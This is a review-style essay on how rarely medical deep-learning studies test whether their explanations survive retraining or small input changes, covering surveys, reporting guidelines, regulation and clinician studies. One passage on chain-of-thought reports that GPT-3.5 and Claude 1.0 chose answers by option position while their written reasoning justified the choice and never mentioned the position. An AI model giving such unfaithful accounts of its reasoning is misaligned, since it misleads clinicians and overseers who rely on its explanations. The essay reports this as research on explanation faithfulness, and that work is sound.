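Another 2026 paper, *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, compared three networks of different designs that diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Agreement between their predictions was above 0.99, but the correlations between their LIME explanations were below 0.26. LIME's random sampling may account for some of this gap. The paper also reports that when a prediction was wrong, the explanation tended to highlight areas outside the lungs, which suggests that the explanations did contain some information about the networks.

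Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026) trained networks on molecular data to recognise which strain of influenza, if any, had infected a sample of lung cells (*Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*). They used SHAP to rank proteins, fats and other molecules by how much the networks relied on them. Some molecules that ranked high in one training run fell into the lower half in another. One of their two datasets had about 2,500 molecules but only 60 samples, which meant that many different combinations could separate the groups equally well.

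### Explanations that proved stable

The clearest recent example of stable explanations comes from summaries of many attribution maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) presents a method for detecting whether a network relies on a misleading feature. It scores image regions by importance and correlates the scores between models trained for different purposes. The researchers acknowledge that attribution maps can vary with the seed, but when they retrained all the models with new seeds, two of the three types of correlation were highly stable and the third was reasonably stable. A conclusion about broad regions can therefore hold after retraining even if individual heatmaps change.

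Explanations built into a network can still be unstable. P-NET is a network for patients' mutation data whose internal units stand for real biological concepts, so researchers can rank those concepts by importance. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, trained it repeatedly and found that the ranking varied. They also found a bias from the biological knowledge used to design the network and proposed a way to control both problems.

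*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* reports the same problems in a similar kind of network and gives a reason for each. Rankings are hard to reproduce when the network contains redundant routes from input to output, because training can strengthen any of them. A unit's score also depends partly on how the designers connected it, regardless of the data. Since the connections are the same in every training run, a ranking could look stable because of them rather than because of the data.

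Prototype networks have had a more favourable result. *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification* compares a new design with an older one over three training runs each. The new design's prototypes were more relevant to the diagnosis on average, and their relevance varied much less between runs. But this measures only whether the prototypes were equally relevant each time, so two runs could learn quite different prototypes and get the same score.

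### When two different explanations are both correct

The main objection to retraining checks is that equally accurate networks may rely on different features, so their explanations should differ. Researchers who run these checks accept much of this. Arun and colleagues concede that interpretations need not be the same across models, and Arends and colleagues write that different starting weights can lead to different but "equally valid" internal representations.

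Suppose, for example, that the left and right hippocampus always shrink by the same amount in a group of patients. Network A bases its score on the left side only, network B on the right side only, and network C on the average of the two, so all three make identical predictions for every patient. Their correct explanations, written as the importance of the left and right sides, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The cosine similarity between A's explanation and B's is 0, the lowest possible value for maps without negative scores, even though there is no error in either network or in the explanation method.

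Implementation invariance, the principle Arends and colleagues appeal to, does not apply here. It holds that networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation, but networks A and B compute different functions. They agree on these patients only because the two sides happen to shrink together, and they would give different predictions for a patient with damage on one side only. Two retrained ECG networks can differ in the same way even when both have an AUROC above 0.95.

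The objection is therefore a valid defence of explanation methods, but it doesn't justify the conclusions that researchers usually draw from a heatmap. Someone who had trained only network A might report that Alzheimer's disease affects the left hippocampus and spares the right, while someone who had trained only network B would report the opposite, and the accuracy figures could not show which was correct. A single heatmap can support the claim that a particular network used the left side, but not a claim about the disease, because another network that fits the data equally well uses the right.

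Ellis, Lapera Sancho and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures* that an explanation can be extremely faithful to its model and still not generalise, because a network can learn any of a nearly endless range of features, many of which perform about equally well.

Disagreement between such networks can also be a warning about their predictions. A hospital that installed network A couldn't tell from the test results that the network ignores half of the relevant anatomy. Watson and colleagues go further and take inconsistent explanations as a hint that the networks rely on spurious correlations. That is possible, but explanations can also differ when the networks rely on real signs of disease, as in the hippocampus example, where the disease affects both sides.

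### Telling the two cases apart

When two training runs produce different maps, researchers can test whether the networks differ too. They alter the region highlighted for network A and run both networks on the altered input, then do the same with the region highlighted for network B.

| Result | Likely reason for the different maps |
|---|---|
| Each network's prediction changes only when its own region changes | The networks rely on different features, and both maps may be correct |
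| Both networks' predictions change with either region | The networks rely on similar features, and each map shows only some of them |
| Neither network's prediction changes with either region | The maps are wrong, or the networks can make do with other regions |

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues did this in 2019. When they restored grey matter in the region found for one network, that network almost always classified the patients as healthy. A network from another training run still gave the same altered scans an average Alzheimer's probability of 0.82. The networks had similar accuracy but relied on different parts of the brain. This result matches the first row of the table and is the best direct evidence in medical imaging that the objection describes a real problem.

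Some of the effect may come from the search procedure. A search for the smallest region that changes one network's answer can exploit quirks that another network would not share. Repeating the exchange with larger regions, or with a method that does not search for a minimum, would show how much the search contributes.

None of the four ECG experiments tested one network with a map made for another. Correlations of 0.41 to 0.65 could therefore reflect unreliable methods, networks that really differ, or both. In the fourth experiment, Arends and colleagues altered the points that a map highlighted and measured the effect on performance. Altering the points that Grad-CAM highlighted had so little effect that this method, at least, seems unreliable.

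Simulated data could also help separate the two explanations. If the classes differ in only one place, as in the simulations of when an EEG signal occurred, an accurate network can use little else. If the maps still varied between training runs, the method would be the likely cause. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal used their simulations to measure accuracy, but the same data would suit a retraining check. The version with signals at different places on the scalp would suit this check less well, because electrical activity spreads to all the electrodes and a network could pick it up from any of them.

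Claborne and colleagues took a third approach, training a random forest on only the top-ranked molecules from different networks. If two quite different lists allow equally good predictions, the molecules are probably interchangeable, like the two sides of the hippocampus. That result would show that both lists contain the necessary information, but not that either network used it. The researchers present the test as a supplement rather than a way to establish which molecules matter.

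For claims about a disease, researchers can also train many networks and keep only the findings that recur. Ellis and colleagues trained networks on 50 different splits of EEGs from 30 people with depression and 28 without. For each pair of electrodes, they tested whether the correlation between the networks' internal signals differed between the two groups. Of the 171 pairs, 14 differed significantly in more than 80% of the splits with one network design and 13 with another, and eight pairs met that threshold with both designs. Other findings from the same networks, such as stronger responses to fast brain waves in people with depression, were significant in only 20% to 40% of the splits.

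A paper based on a single split could have reported any of these findings with equal confidence. The eight pairs are better supported, but less firmly than the 80% suggests. The researchers cut each recording into 30-second pieces that started 2.5 seconds apart, so neighbouring pieces were nearly identical, yet they treated the pieces as separate observations in the significance tests. All 50 splits also drew on the same 58 people, so anything peculiar to this group would recur across splits as reliably as a real sign of depression. Only recordings from other people could distinguish the two.

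## How far can the surveys' counts be relied on?

The surveys' counts are good evidence that most medical deep-learning studies report no test of whether their explanations are robust, but they don't reliably establish an exact rate. The 17% from brain imaging could easily be a few percent or more than a quarter, depending on what counts as a test and how well those 75 studies represent the field. The main problems recur across surveys, and some raise the rate while others lower it.

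### Tests that nobody reported

Reviewers can count only what a paper mentions. If researchers retrained a network and compared the heatmaps but did not report the comparison, the survey records no test, which makes the rate of testing look lower than it is. Researchers may be most tempted to leave out tests that the explanations failed, so the published results may also look too favourable.

Reviewers can also miss tests that a paper describes. Nauta and colleagues, who surveyed AI research in general, read only the main text of each paper, not the appendices, where authors often put secondary checks. Two reviewers independently judged whether each of 81 papers belonged in the survey, and they disagreed on 13. Many of the 81 were difficult cases, but deciding whether a paper tested robustness can be just as difficult.

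These errors would have to be very large to change the overall finding. For a majority of the brain-imaging studies to have tested robustness, Munroe and colleagues would have had to miss tests in 25 of the 62 studies they recorded as having none, or 40%. The rate of reported tests is also the right one for a reader deciding whether to believe a published heatmap, because a test that the paper leaves out doesn't help them decide.

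### What counts as a test

The definition of a robustness test has a larger effect on the count. In brain imaging, it ranged from one of the 75 studies under a narrow definition to 14 under a broad one. There is no common usage for reviewers to follow.

Dembinsky and colleagues compared the terms in earlier frameworks for judging explanations. Three works use "stability" to mean continuity, and three others use "robustness". The first three also use "stability" for whether a method gives the same result when run twice, which other authors call "consistency". One benchmark uses "stability" for harmless changes to the input and "fragility" for deliberate attacks.

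The definitions Dembinsky and colleagues settled on leave out the retraining check. A count using those definitions would include at most three of the 75 brain-imaging studies (4%), namely the continuity study and the two that varied settings.

Other classifications put robustness tests in a different category. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanations for language models, describes a test of how stable importance scores are when the model's configuration or the input changes. It lists this test under faithfulness, so a reviewer who followed it would not count the test as one of robustness.

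Surveys can also overstate the rate. If reviewers accept agreement between explanation methods as robustness, or put robustness and fidelity in one category, they count studies that never checked whether an explanation would stay the same. In the survey of health records and signals, accepting agreement between methods or models raised the rate from 4% to 21%.

Even with a fixed definition of a robustness test, a simple count gives a study that varied one setting the same weight as one that trained ten networks. The share of studies with a thorough test must therefore be lower than the reported share.

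### How much could be chance?

Small samples make a rate uncertain without pushing it up or down. Suppose the 75 brain-imaging studies were a random sample from a much larger field. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a range of plausible rates for that field:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (13/75 = 0.173), n is the number of studies, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.189 ± 0.085, or roughly 10% to 27%. The midpoint is slightly above the observed 17% because the formula pulls estimates from small samples towards 50%. The table shows the same calculation for three other surveys.

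| Field | Studies with a test | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain imaging | 13 of 75 | 17% | 10% to 27% |
| Dementia | 1 of 92 | 1% | 0.2% to 6% |
| Speech | 3 of 13 | 23% | 8% to 50% |
| Breast cancer | 1 of 59 | 2% | 0.3% to 9% |

The speech survey is too small to show whether tests are rare or fairly common in that field. The intervals for brain imaging and dementia do not overlap, although the two surveys share at least eight studies, so chance probably does not explain the gap between 17% and 1%. The gap more likely comes from differences in how the surveys defined a test and how carefully the reviewers looked for tests.

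The surveys included every study that matched their search terms and criteria rather than a random sample. Some criteria, such as the brain-imaging survey's exclusion of poor work, probably raised the rate of robustness testing.

The formula also assumes that the studies are independent, but many share data, software or authors. If the 75 brain-imaging studies carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the interval would widen to between 9% and 30%. Such intervals don't account for missed tests or disputed definitions, which matter more than chance here.

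### Simpler models and old searches

Most of the surveys outside brain imaging cover simpler models as well as neural networks, so their rates are probably too high as estimates for deep learning. Retraining a model to test its explanations is usually quick for a random forest on a table of patient features but can take days for a network on thousands of scans. In the small speech survey, for example, the most informative stability test came from a study of a random forest.

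Including simple models could also make the surveys understate how often deep-learning studies test robustness, because users of models without random starting weights, such as logistic regression, have less reason to run a seed check. Separate rates of robustness testing for deep learning and simpler models would settle the question, but the surveys do not give them.

The counts are also out of date by the time they appear. The survey by Nauta and colleagues first appeared in 2022 but covers papers only up to 2020. Munroe and colleagues published their survey in July 2024, and its methods section gives no date for the search. The 17% therefore describes practice from at least two and a half years ago.

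The older counts may not reflect current practice. Among the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, the share with some quantitative evaluation rose slightly between 2016 and 2020, and the share that offered only examples fell. They also cite two earlier surveys that found lower rates of evaluation, 5% and 21%. If medical researchers followed the same trend, the older medical counts would be somewhat too low for today.

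That trend is for evaluation in general, and robustness tests may not have followed it. Checking this fairly would require applying one definition to studies from the same field in different years, and none of these surveys did that for robustness.

### Is medicine unusual?

Nauta and colleagues provide the best comparison with AI research outside medicine. They searched the titles of papers from twelve leading AI conferences for words such as "explain" and "interpret", and found 361 relevant papers from 2014 to 2020. Of these, 312 introduced a new explanation method. Among those 312 papers, 33% supported the method only with examples, typically a few explanations that looked convincing, while 58% included quantitative tests and 22% included studies with users.

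Their survey does not give a rate for robustness, but its tables list the papers that used each kind of test. They list 22 different papers (6% of the 361) under continuity and two (0.6%) under consistency. One of those two compared importance scores between networks with different random starting weights. The other changed a setting of its explanation method, the reference input used for comparison.

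| Check | AI conferences (361 papers) | Brain imaging (75 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 22 (6%) | 1 (1%) |
| New starting weights | 1 (0.3%) | 2 (3%) |
| Numerical comparison with an expected explanation | 62 (17%) | 18 (24%) |

On this evidence, medical researchers are not unusually careless. The brain-imaging studies tested continuity less often than the conference papers but compared different starting weights more often. The counts are so small that both differences could be due to chance. In both groups, researchers checked whether explanations matched their expectations much more often than they checked whether the explanations were stable.

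The conference papers might be expected to test their explanations more often than the medical studies, because most of them proposed a new explanation method, while most medical studies applied an existing one. At conferences focused on applications, about half of the papers that introduced a method supported it only with examples, compared with about 20% to 30% at more theoretical conferences. Medical studies are applications too, so their low rates of testing fit a wider pattern of weaker testing in applied work.

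The comparison is limited because Nauta and colleagues had no category for changes of dataset or preprocessing, which account for several of the brain-imaging tests. They also missed papers whose titles named a specific technique, such as "saliency maps", without using a general word like "explain".

### The "fewer than 1%" figure

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure, also for AI in general, for tests with people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large research database, then searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", which left 253 papers to read. Of these, 16 were off topic and 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested explanations with people.

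This is not a rate of robustness testing, since a study with users does not show whether retraining the network would change the explanation.

The 0.7% is also almost certainly too low, because Suh and colleagues counted every paper without one of their phrases as having no human test. Each phrase was a word such as "human" or "user" followed directly by a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", so an abstract reporting that twelve radiologists had rated the heatmaps would not match.

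Two other surveys suggest that the search missed a lot. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) included 82 user studies from healthcare alone, even after excluding any in which a person had simulated the AI or the participants lacked relevant knowledge. The 22% that Nauta and colleagues found at twelve conferences amounts to about 69 more papers. Together, these exceed the 128 that Suh and colleagues found in the whole field.

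Suh and colleagues note that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include a human test, so their broader conclusion that most papers include none is sound. The percentage also depends on which papers are included in the total. The 128 papers that tested explanations with people make up 54% of the 237 relevant papers that used one of the phrases.

Medical surveys that rely on explicit mentions have a milder version of this problem, because in most of them the authors read the full text of every study they counted.

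### Written explanations

The medical counts mainly concern heatmaps and feature rankings. Large language models, which now also answer medical questions, can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Many do this with a chain of thought, reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain-of-thought. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to judge how much each paper relied on the steps a model writes out as an account of what that model had computed. A central claim depended on reading the steps this way in 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%), compared with 22% of all 1,000 papers. The 95% interval for medicine is wide, from about 26% to 56%, because there are only 35 papers, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some of them. The figure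 also does not cover medical papers that do not use chains of thought.

Such explanations are worth testing. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment with two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, in which researchers rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct answer in the examples was always in the same position. The models then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the position and instead justified whatever answer they had chosen. Because the order of the options changed the answer as well as the explanation, this was not a pure test of the explanation's robustness. Newer models may also behave differently.

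The usual measures of similarity are hard to apply to text. Two explanations can give the same reasons in different words, or differ only in one important word, such as "left" instead of "right", so someone has to compare their meaning. Of the 41 groups of measures that Dembinsky and colleagues identified, researchers had applied only two to written explanations, although another 15 could probably be adapted. One of the two already applied tests continuity, so at least one suitable kind of test exists.

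Surveys of medical language models use "robustness" mainly to describe the models' answers. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) defines it as giving correct answers when a question contains spelling mistakes, unusual phrasing or misleading details. The survey covers explanations under a separate heading and judges them by whether the model gives one and how accurate and clear it is. It also mentions generating several chains of reasoning for the same question and comparing them, which resembles a robustness check but is used there mainly to help estimate how confident the model should be.

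Recent studies of medical language models have focused on fidelity. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tests commercial models by removing elements that their written reasoning mentions and checking whether the answer changes. It also tests whether irrelevant features, such as the position of an answer, influence the models. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), on clinical decision support, describes consistency as a misleading indicator of faithfulness. The same caution applies to heatmaps.

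A search of arXiv found no survey from 2026 that counts how many medical studies tested the robustness of written explanations. One may exist in a medical journal, but for now the rate is unknown. The 17% from brain imaging cannot be used in its place, because none of the tests counted in that figure involved a written explanation.

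## Why are the tests rare, and who asks for them?

Reviewers read papers but seldom interview the people who wrote them, so the surveys show how often robustness tests are missing but not why. The likely causes are that the right explanation is usually unknown, there is no agreed measure, the tests take a lot of computing, software makes heatmaps easy to produce, and journals accept a few chosen examples. Some evidence supports the existence of each condition, but how much they influence researchers is conjecture.

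Researchers also face little outside pressure to run these tests. Two leading reporting guidelines for medical AI, CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI, do not require authors to test whether their explanations are robust, and the EU's AI Act does not prescribe any explanation method.

### Possible causes

Munroe and colleagues point out that explanations are hard to evaluate because the right answer is usually unknown. Anyone can see whether a heatmap for a photograph of a castle highlights the turrets, but recognising the signs of a brain disease takes years of medical training, and few clinicians have time to help. This is a good reason for the shortage of numerical checks against biology, but not for leaving out robustness tests, which compare two explanations with each other and don't require knowing the right answer. Yet more of the 75 brain-imaging studies ran numerical checks against a ground truth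 than tested robustness.

The lack of an agreed measure may be a more direct obstacle. Munroe and colleagues call for a standard set of measures, and Arends and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to decide which attribution method suits a given task. Suppose a research group finds a correlation of 0.6 between the maps from two training runs. Without an accepted threshold, the group cannot say whether the explanation passed, and a journal's reviewers may treat the result as a weakness. The group can avoid this problem by leaving out the test. The lack of standards is well documented, but whether it deters researchers from testing is conjecture.

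Computing time is a real obstacle, but it is easy to overestimate. Arends and colleagues report that most of the computing in their ECG study went into making the maps rather than training the networks, so they limited their test set to 250 patients, with 1,351 ECGs. However, they were comparing 12 methods on 90 networks, which took about 1.5 million maps. Testing one method on five networks with the same ECGs would take 6,755 maps, less than 0.5% of that number.

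Networks that process three-dimensional brain scans are more demanding to train, but researchers who use cross-validation already have several networks to compare. The demands of training can explain why few groups run large experiments, but they are a weaker reason for running no test at all.

Software has made heatmaps much easier to produce than to check. Munroe and colleagues attribute the popularity of post hoc methods partly to the ready-made versions in deep-learning packages, and Arends and colleagues took all 12 of their methods from one such package, Captum. A researcher can add a heatmap to a finished model with little extra work, whereas a retraining check requires training more networks and deciding which heatmaps count as similar. This difference in effort probably widens the gap between how many studies include heatmaps and how many test them, though nobody has measured that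 effect in the medical surveys.

Authors can also publish without a test. According to Arends and colleagues, researchers rarely evaluate attribution maps beyond a small set of examples, and choosing favourable examples invites confirmation bias. Stricter journals might change this, but radiology journals rarely make guidelines for AI studies compulsory, according to research cited in Koçak and colleagues' 2025 review of earlier reviews, *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*.

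They also found that studies in the most-cited quarter of journals followed the checklist more closely. Editors' demands may explain this, but those journals may instead attract more careful authors. The finding is about the checklist as a whole, not its item on explanations.

### What the reporting guidelines require

*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) gives the current version of CLAIM, a reporting guideline with 44 items on what authors should include in a paper. Under item 31, authors who use an explanation method should describe it, give its settings and state how they validated it in their study.

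The item calls for validation but does not specify what kind, so authors could satisfy it by reporting that a radiologist found the heatmaps convincing. Elsewhere in the guideline, Tejani and colleagues discourage the term "validation" because it is ambiguous, so its use here is surprising.

Item 30 covers only the robustness of the model, saying that authors should analyse how sensitive it is to different assumptions or initial conditions. Random starting weights are an obvious initial condition, so a group that retrains its network to meet item 30 already has what it needs for a retraining check of its explanations. But the group can meet the item by showing that accuracy hardly changes, without making a second heatmap. Adding a sentence to item 31 that requires authors to report how much their explanations change between training runs would close this gap.

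*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a guideline for models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome from any kind of medical data. None of its 27 items requires authors to validate explanations or test their robustness. The closest is item 12d, under which authors should describe whether and how they measured differences in a model's parameters and performance between hospitals or other groups.

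In a simple regression model, the parameters are the explanation because each one gives the weight of a feature, so comparing them between hospitals is a robustness check. The individual weights of a neural network don't have this meaning, and comparing them would not show whether its heatmaps agree.

Other items in TRIPOD+AI could help indirectly. Under these items, authors should state whether their code is available and give enough detail for others to run the model. With the model, another group could test continuity or randomise the weights. With the code and the data, the group could also retrain the network and compare the explanations.

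### How many authors comply

Many studies do not meet even CLAIM's modest requirement. Koçak and colleagues examined individual scores for 421 studies published between 1997 and 2024, using the 2020 version of the checklist, in which item 31 also asks how authors validated their explanation methods. Fewer than half of the studies to which this item applied met it. Reporting on the item improved somewhat over the whole period but showed no comparable trend after CLAIM appeared in 2020, though a few years may be too short to judge the checklist's effect.

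The rate was much lower in a survey by Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues (2025), *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, which scored 325 studies and found that 12.9% met item 31 and 13.8% met item 30. A study with no explanation could also miss item 31, so the 12.9% is not the share of explanations that researchers validated. About two thirds of the studies combined hand-designed features with simpler machine learning, so many had less need for a heatmap.

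The figure is more useful as an upper limit. A study that reported a robustness test of its explanations should have met item 31, so if the reviewers scored the studies correctly, at most about 13% reported such a test. The true share is probably much lower, because other forms of validation also satisfy the item.

A vague requirement is also hard to score. *Deep learning in rib fracture imaging* applied a shorter checklist, MAIC-10, to 25 studies and found that 36% properly addressed explainability. The raters agreed perfectly on whether a study had described the clinical need, but they agreed poorly on explainability, with a kappa of 0.19 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

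A study can also score well overall without explaining its model. In *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of dental imaging, the studies met an average of 73% of CLAIM's items, but only one reported an explanation method.

### Broader principles and the law

FUTURE-AI is a set of recommendations for trustworthy medical AI that goes beyond reporting. The version for medical imaging, *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues, 2021), draws on the experience of five large European projects. Its checklist has 55 points under six principles, including robustness and explainability.

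Spaanderman and colleagues used a later version of the guideline with 30 items, three on robustness and two on explainability. They discuss the robustness items as questions about the AI tool, such as whether its developers identified possible sources of bias and trained it on representative data. A good robustness score would therefore be little evidence that a heatmap is stable. On average, the tumour studies earned 14% of the available points for robustness and 4% for explainability. Spaanderman and colleagues had expected low totals because the guideline is recent and demanding.

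The EU's AI Act imposes a general duty of transparency. According to the review *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), high-risk systems must come with enough information for the people and organisations using them to interpret the outputs, understand the limitations and exercise effective oversight. The Act does not prescribe heatmaps, SHAP or any other method. A manufacturer may use a heatmap to help meet the duty, but the Act sets no specific standard for how stable the heatmap must be.

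A regulator could argue that a heatmap does not help anyone interpret a scan if it depends on the random seed. This argument would rest on an interpretation of the general duty, not on an explicit rule about robustness.

Barbosa and colleagues cite an earlier review that found a similar lack of specific requirements for explanation methods in the framework of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. This account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the text of the reporting guidelines.

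### A framework from FDA researchers

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four FDA employees, proposes a more detailed way to test explanations. It is research and not official guidance, so manufacturers are not obliged to follow it.

The framework has four criteria, which developers should test in a fixed order. The first is consistency, which means the same as continuity, followed by plausibility and fidelity. The last is usefulness, or whether the explanation helps clinicians perform a task better or faster. Only a study with medical professionals can measure usefulness, so an explanation should pass the first three tests before anyone pays for such a study.

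Lago and colleagues measure consistency by comparing heatmaps from before and after a change to the image. They use the structural similarity index, the overlap between highlighted areas, and the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels.

Their worked example uses 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contain one lesion. Software placed the lesions, so their positions are known exactly. The researchers had trained a network to find lesions with a 7 mm radius in fatty breast tissue, which it did perfectly. They tested it on lesions with a 5 mm radius to make the task harder.

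Lago and colleagues applied two methods related to Grad-CAM. Eigen CAM extracts the dominant pattern from the network's feature maps, while Ablation CAM removes parts of the network and measures the effect on the prediction. They varied the simulated X-ray dose and rotated the images, then turned the rotated heatmaps back before comparing them. The network's accuracy stayed stable, but all three measures of heatmap similarity fluctuated noticeably. Ablation CAM located the lesions better than Eigen CAM and reflected the network more faithfully. The example did not assess the usefulness of the explanations.

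Some of this fluctuation is only weak evidence of a fault. The example includes a rotation of 50 degrees, which is not a small change. Predictions for individual images can also change while average accuracy stays stable, and the heatmaps for those images should then change too. Changing the dose is a more realistic test, because hospitals use different doses.

The order of the tests can also cause problems. Lago and colleagues give the example of a network that tells sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlighted this information would be faithful but implausible, so it could fail the second test before anyone measured its fidelity. That may be acceptable when the heatmap is for clinicians, the framework's main audience. But developers looking for faults in a network should test fidelity first, or they may discard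 the heatmap that reveals the fault.

Lago and colleagues set no pass mark and leave developers to justify one for each application. Their tests also do not include retraining the network, so an explanation could pass the consistency test and still depend on the random seed. That dependence matters less for a manufacturer that sells one fixed network, because every hospital receives the same weights. It becomes important when the manufacturer retrains the network for an update and clinicians find that the heatmaps have changed.

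The framework also includes a scorecard on which developers record the explanation method, its intended users and task, its known failures and the test results. This would make robustness tests a regular part of a medical device's documentation.

### What to do about unstable explanations

Munroe and colleagues recommend that brain-imaging researchers average explanations over cross-validation folds and several training runs, and check how the explanations change under other reasonable choices of preprocessing and settings. They also recommend preparing all scans in the same way when combining datasets, and evaluating explanations on the whole test set instead of a few selected patients.

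A simple calculation shows how much averaging can help. Suppose the maps from any two runs have a correlation of r, and the differences between runs are random and unrelated. If two groups each average the maps from k runs, the expected correlation between their averages is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Averaging over five runs would raise the correlations for most methods in the ECG study from between 0.41 and 0.65 to between 0.78 and 0.90. This is a large gain for four extra networks, but it applies only to the average map.

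An average map can also fail to match any of the individual networks. In the earlier example, two networks each used a different side of the hippocampus, so their average map would highlight both sides. That map may be a fair summary of the disease, but it does not correctly explain either network's prediction, and a hospital that uses only one of the networks needs that network's own explanation. Researchers who average their maps should therefore also show how much the individual maps differ.

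Munroe and colleagues also recommend using several post hoc methods, such as occlusion, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM, together with one explanation built into the model. They suggest giving priority to features that all the methods highlight. This is a cautious way to choose regions for further study, but it can miss relevant ones and does not replace retraining.

### A test that a small group could afford

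A small research group could combine these recommendations into three checks on 100 patients. Before making any maps, the group should choose the explanation method, its settings and a similarity measure, and draw the patients at random from the test set, so that it can't select favourable examples. Pearson correlation inside the brain is a suitable measure for brain scans.

| Check | What the group does | Extra networks to train | Maps to make |
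|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains five networks that differ only in the random seed, and compares their maps for each patient | 4 | 500 |
| Small input change | Adds faint noise to each scan, confirms that the prediction hardly changes, and compares the new map with the old one | 0 | 100 |
| Weight randomisation | Randomises the weights of one trained network and checks that its maps change | 0 | 100 |

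The total is 700 maps, less than 0.05% of the number in the ECG study. Five networks form ten pairs, enough for a rough estimate of how much the seed matters. A group that cannot train four extra networks could compare its cross-validation networks and note that their training data also differ. A group with only one network can still run the second and third checks and state that it did not test retraining.

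The group also needs a standard for judging the results, which it can get from its existing maps by measuring how similar different patients' maps are within each network. Maps of the same patient from different training runs should be clearly more similar than that. If they are not, the group should not present a single heatmap as evidence about a patient. It could still report a finding about the disease if the same regions stand out in the average maps of all five networks, preferably after confirming the finding on patients from another hospital.

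In the paper, the group should report the typical correlation and the result for the ten patients whose maps changed most. A short paragraph with these figures, the settings and the outcome of the other two checks would also satisfy the CLAIM item on how the authors validated their explanations.

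## What do the low rates imply for clinical trust?

The case against relying on untested explanations is a short argument:

1. Researchers and developers offer clinicians explanations as a reason to trust a model's output.
2. An explanation that changes for irrelevant reasons is a poor reason for trust.
3. Most studies have not checked whether their explanations change in this way.
4. Most published explanations have therefore not yet earned that trust.

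The argument is broadly sound when a doctor uses an explanation to judge one patient's result. It is weaker when a developer uses an explanation to look for faults, and it has no bearing on whether the model is accurate. Experiments with clinicians suggest that robustness tests alone would not make explanations safe to rely on, because clinicians can follow wrong advice even when the explanation shows that it is wrong.

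### Do clinicians treat explanations as a reason for trust?

Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, write that explanations let physicians check a prediction against medical knowledge. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 16 studies that asked doctors, nurses and other hospital staff about tools with explanations. In nine of them, checking the tool's output was a major reason for wanting an explanation.

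Staff were also more willing to accept a prediction that agreed with what they already knew. One participant said that if an algorithm kept naming an unfamiliar biomarker, they would wonder whether it was "spitting out utter nonsense". Checking a prediction against prior knowledge tests whether it is plausible, but cannot show whether the explanation is stable.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The table gives the effects in the studies that measured each outcome directly. "Safety" means whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions.

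| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations usually raised trust, so the first premise is largely right. But the evidence is weak, because 65% of the studies involved ten or fewer clinicians and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias. They recorded no outcomes concerning the stability of the explanations.

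The row on diagnostic decisions looks more favorable than it should. Ud Din and colleagues count a study of 35 neurosurgeons among the positive results. The neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad maps, but it was already 87.7% with predictions alone, and the further gain from the maps was not statistically significant. When the neurosurgeons changed a decision because of the maps, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

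Clinicians can also ignore explanations. In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw a model's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays during routine work, and they did not change their diagnoses.

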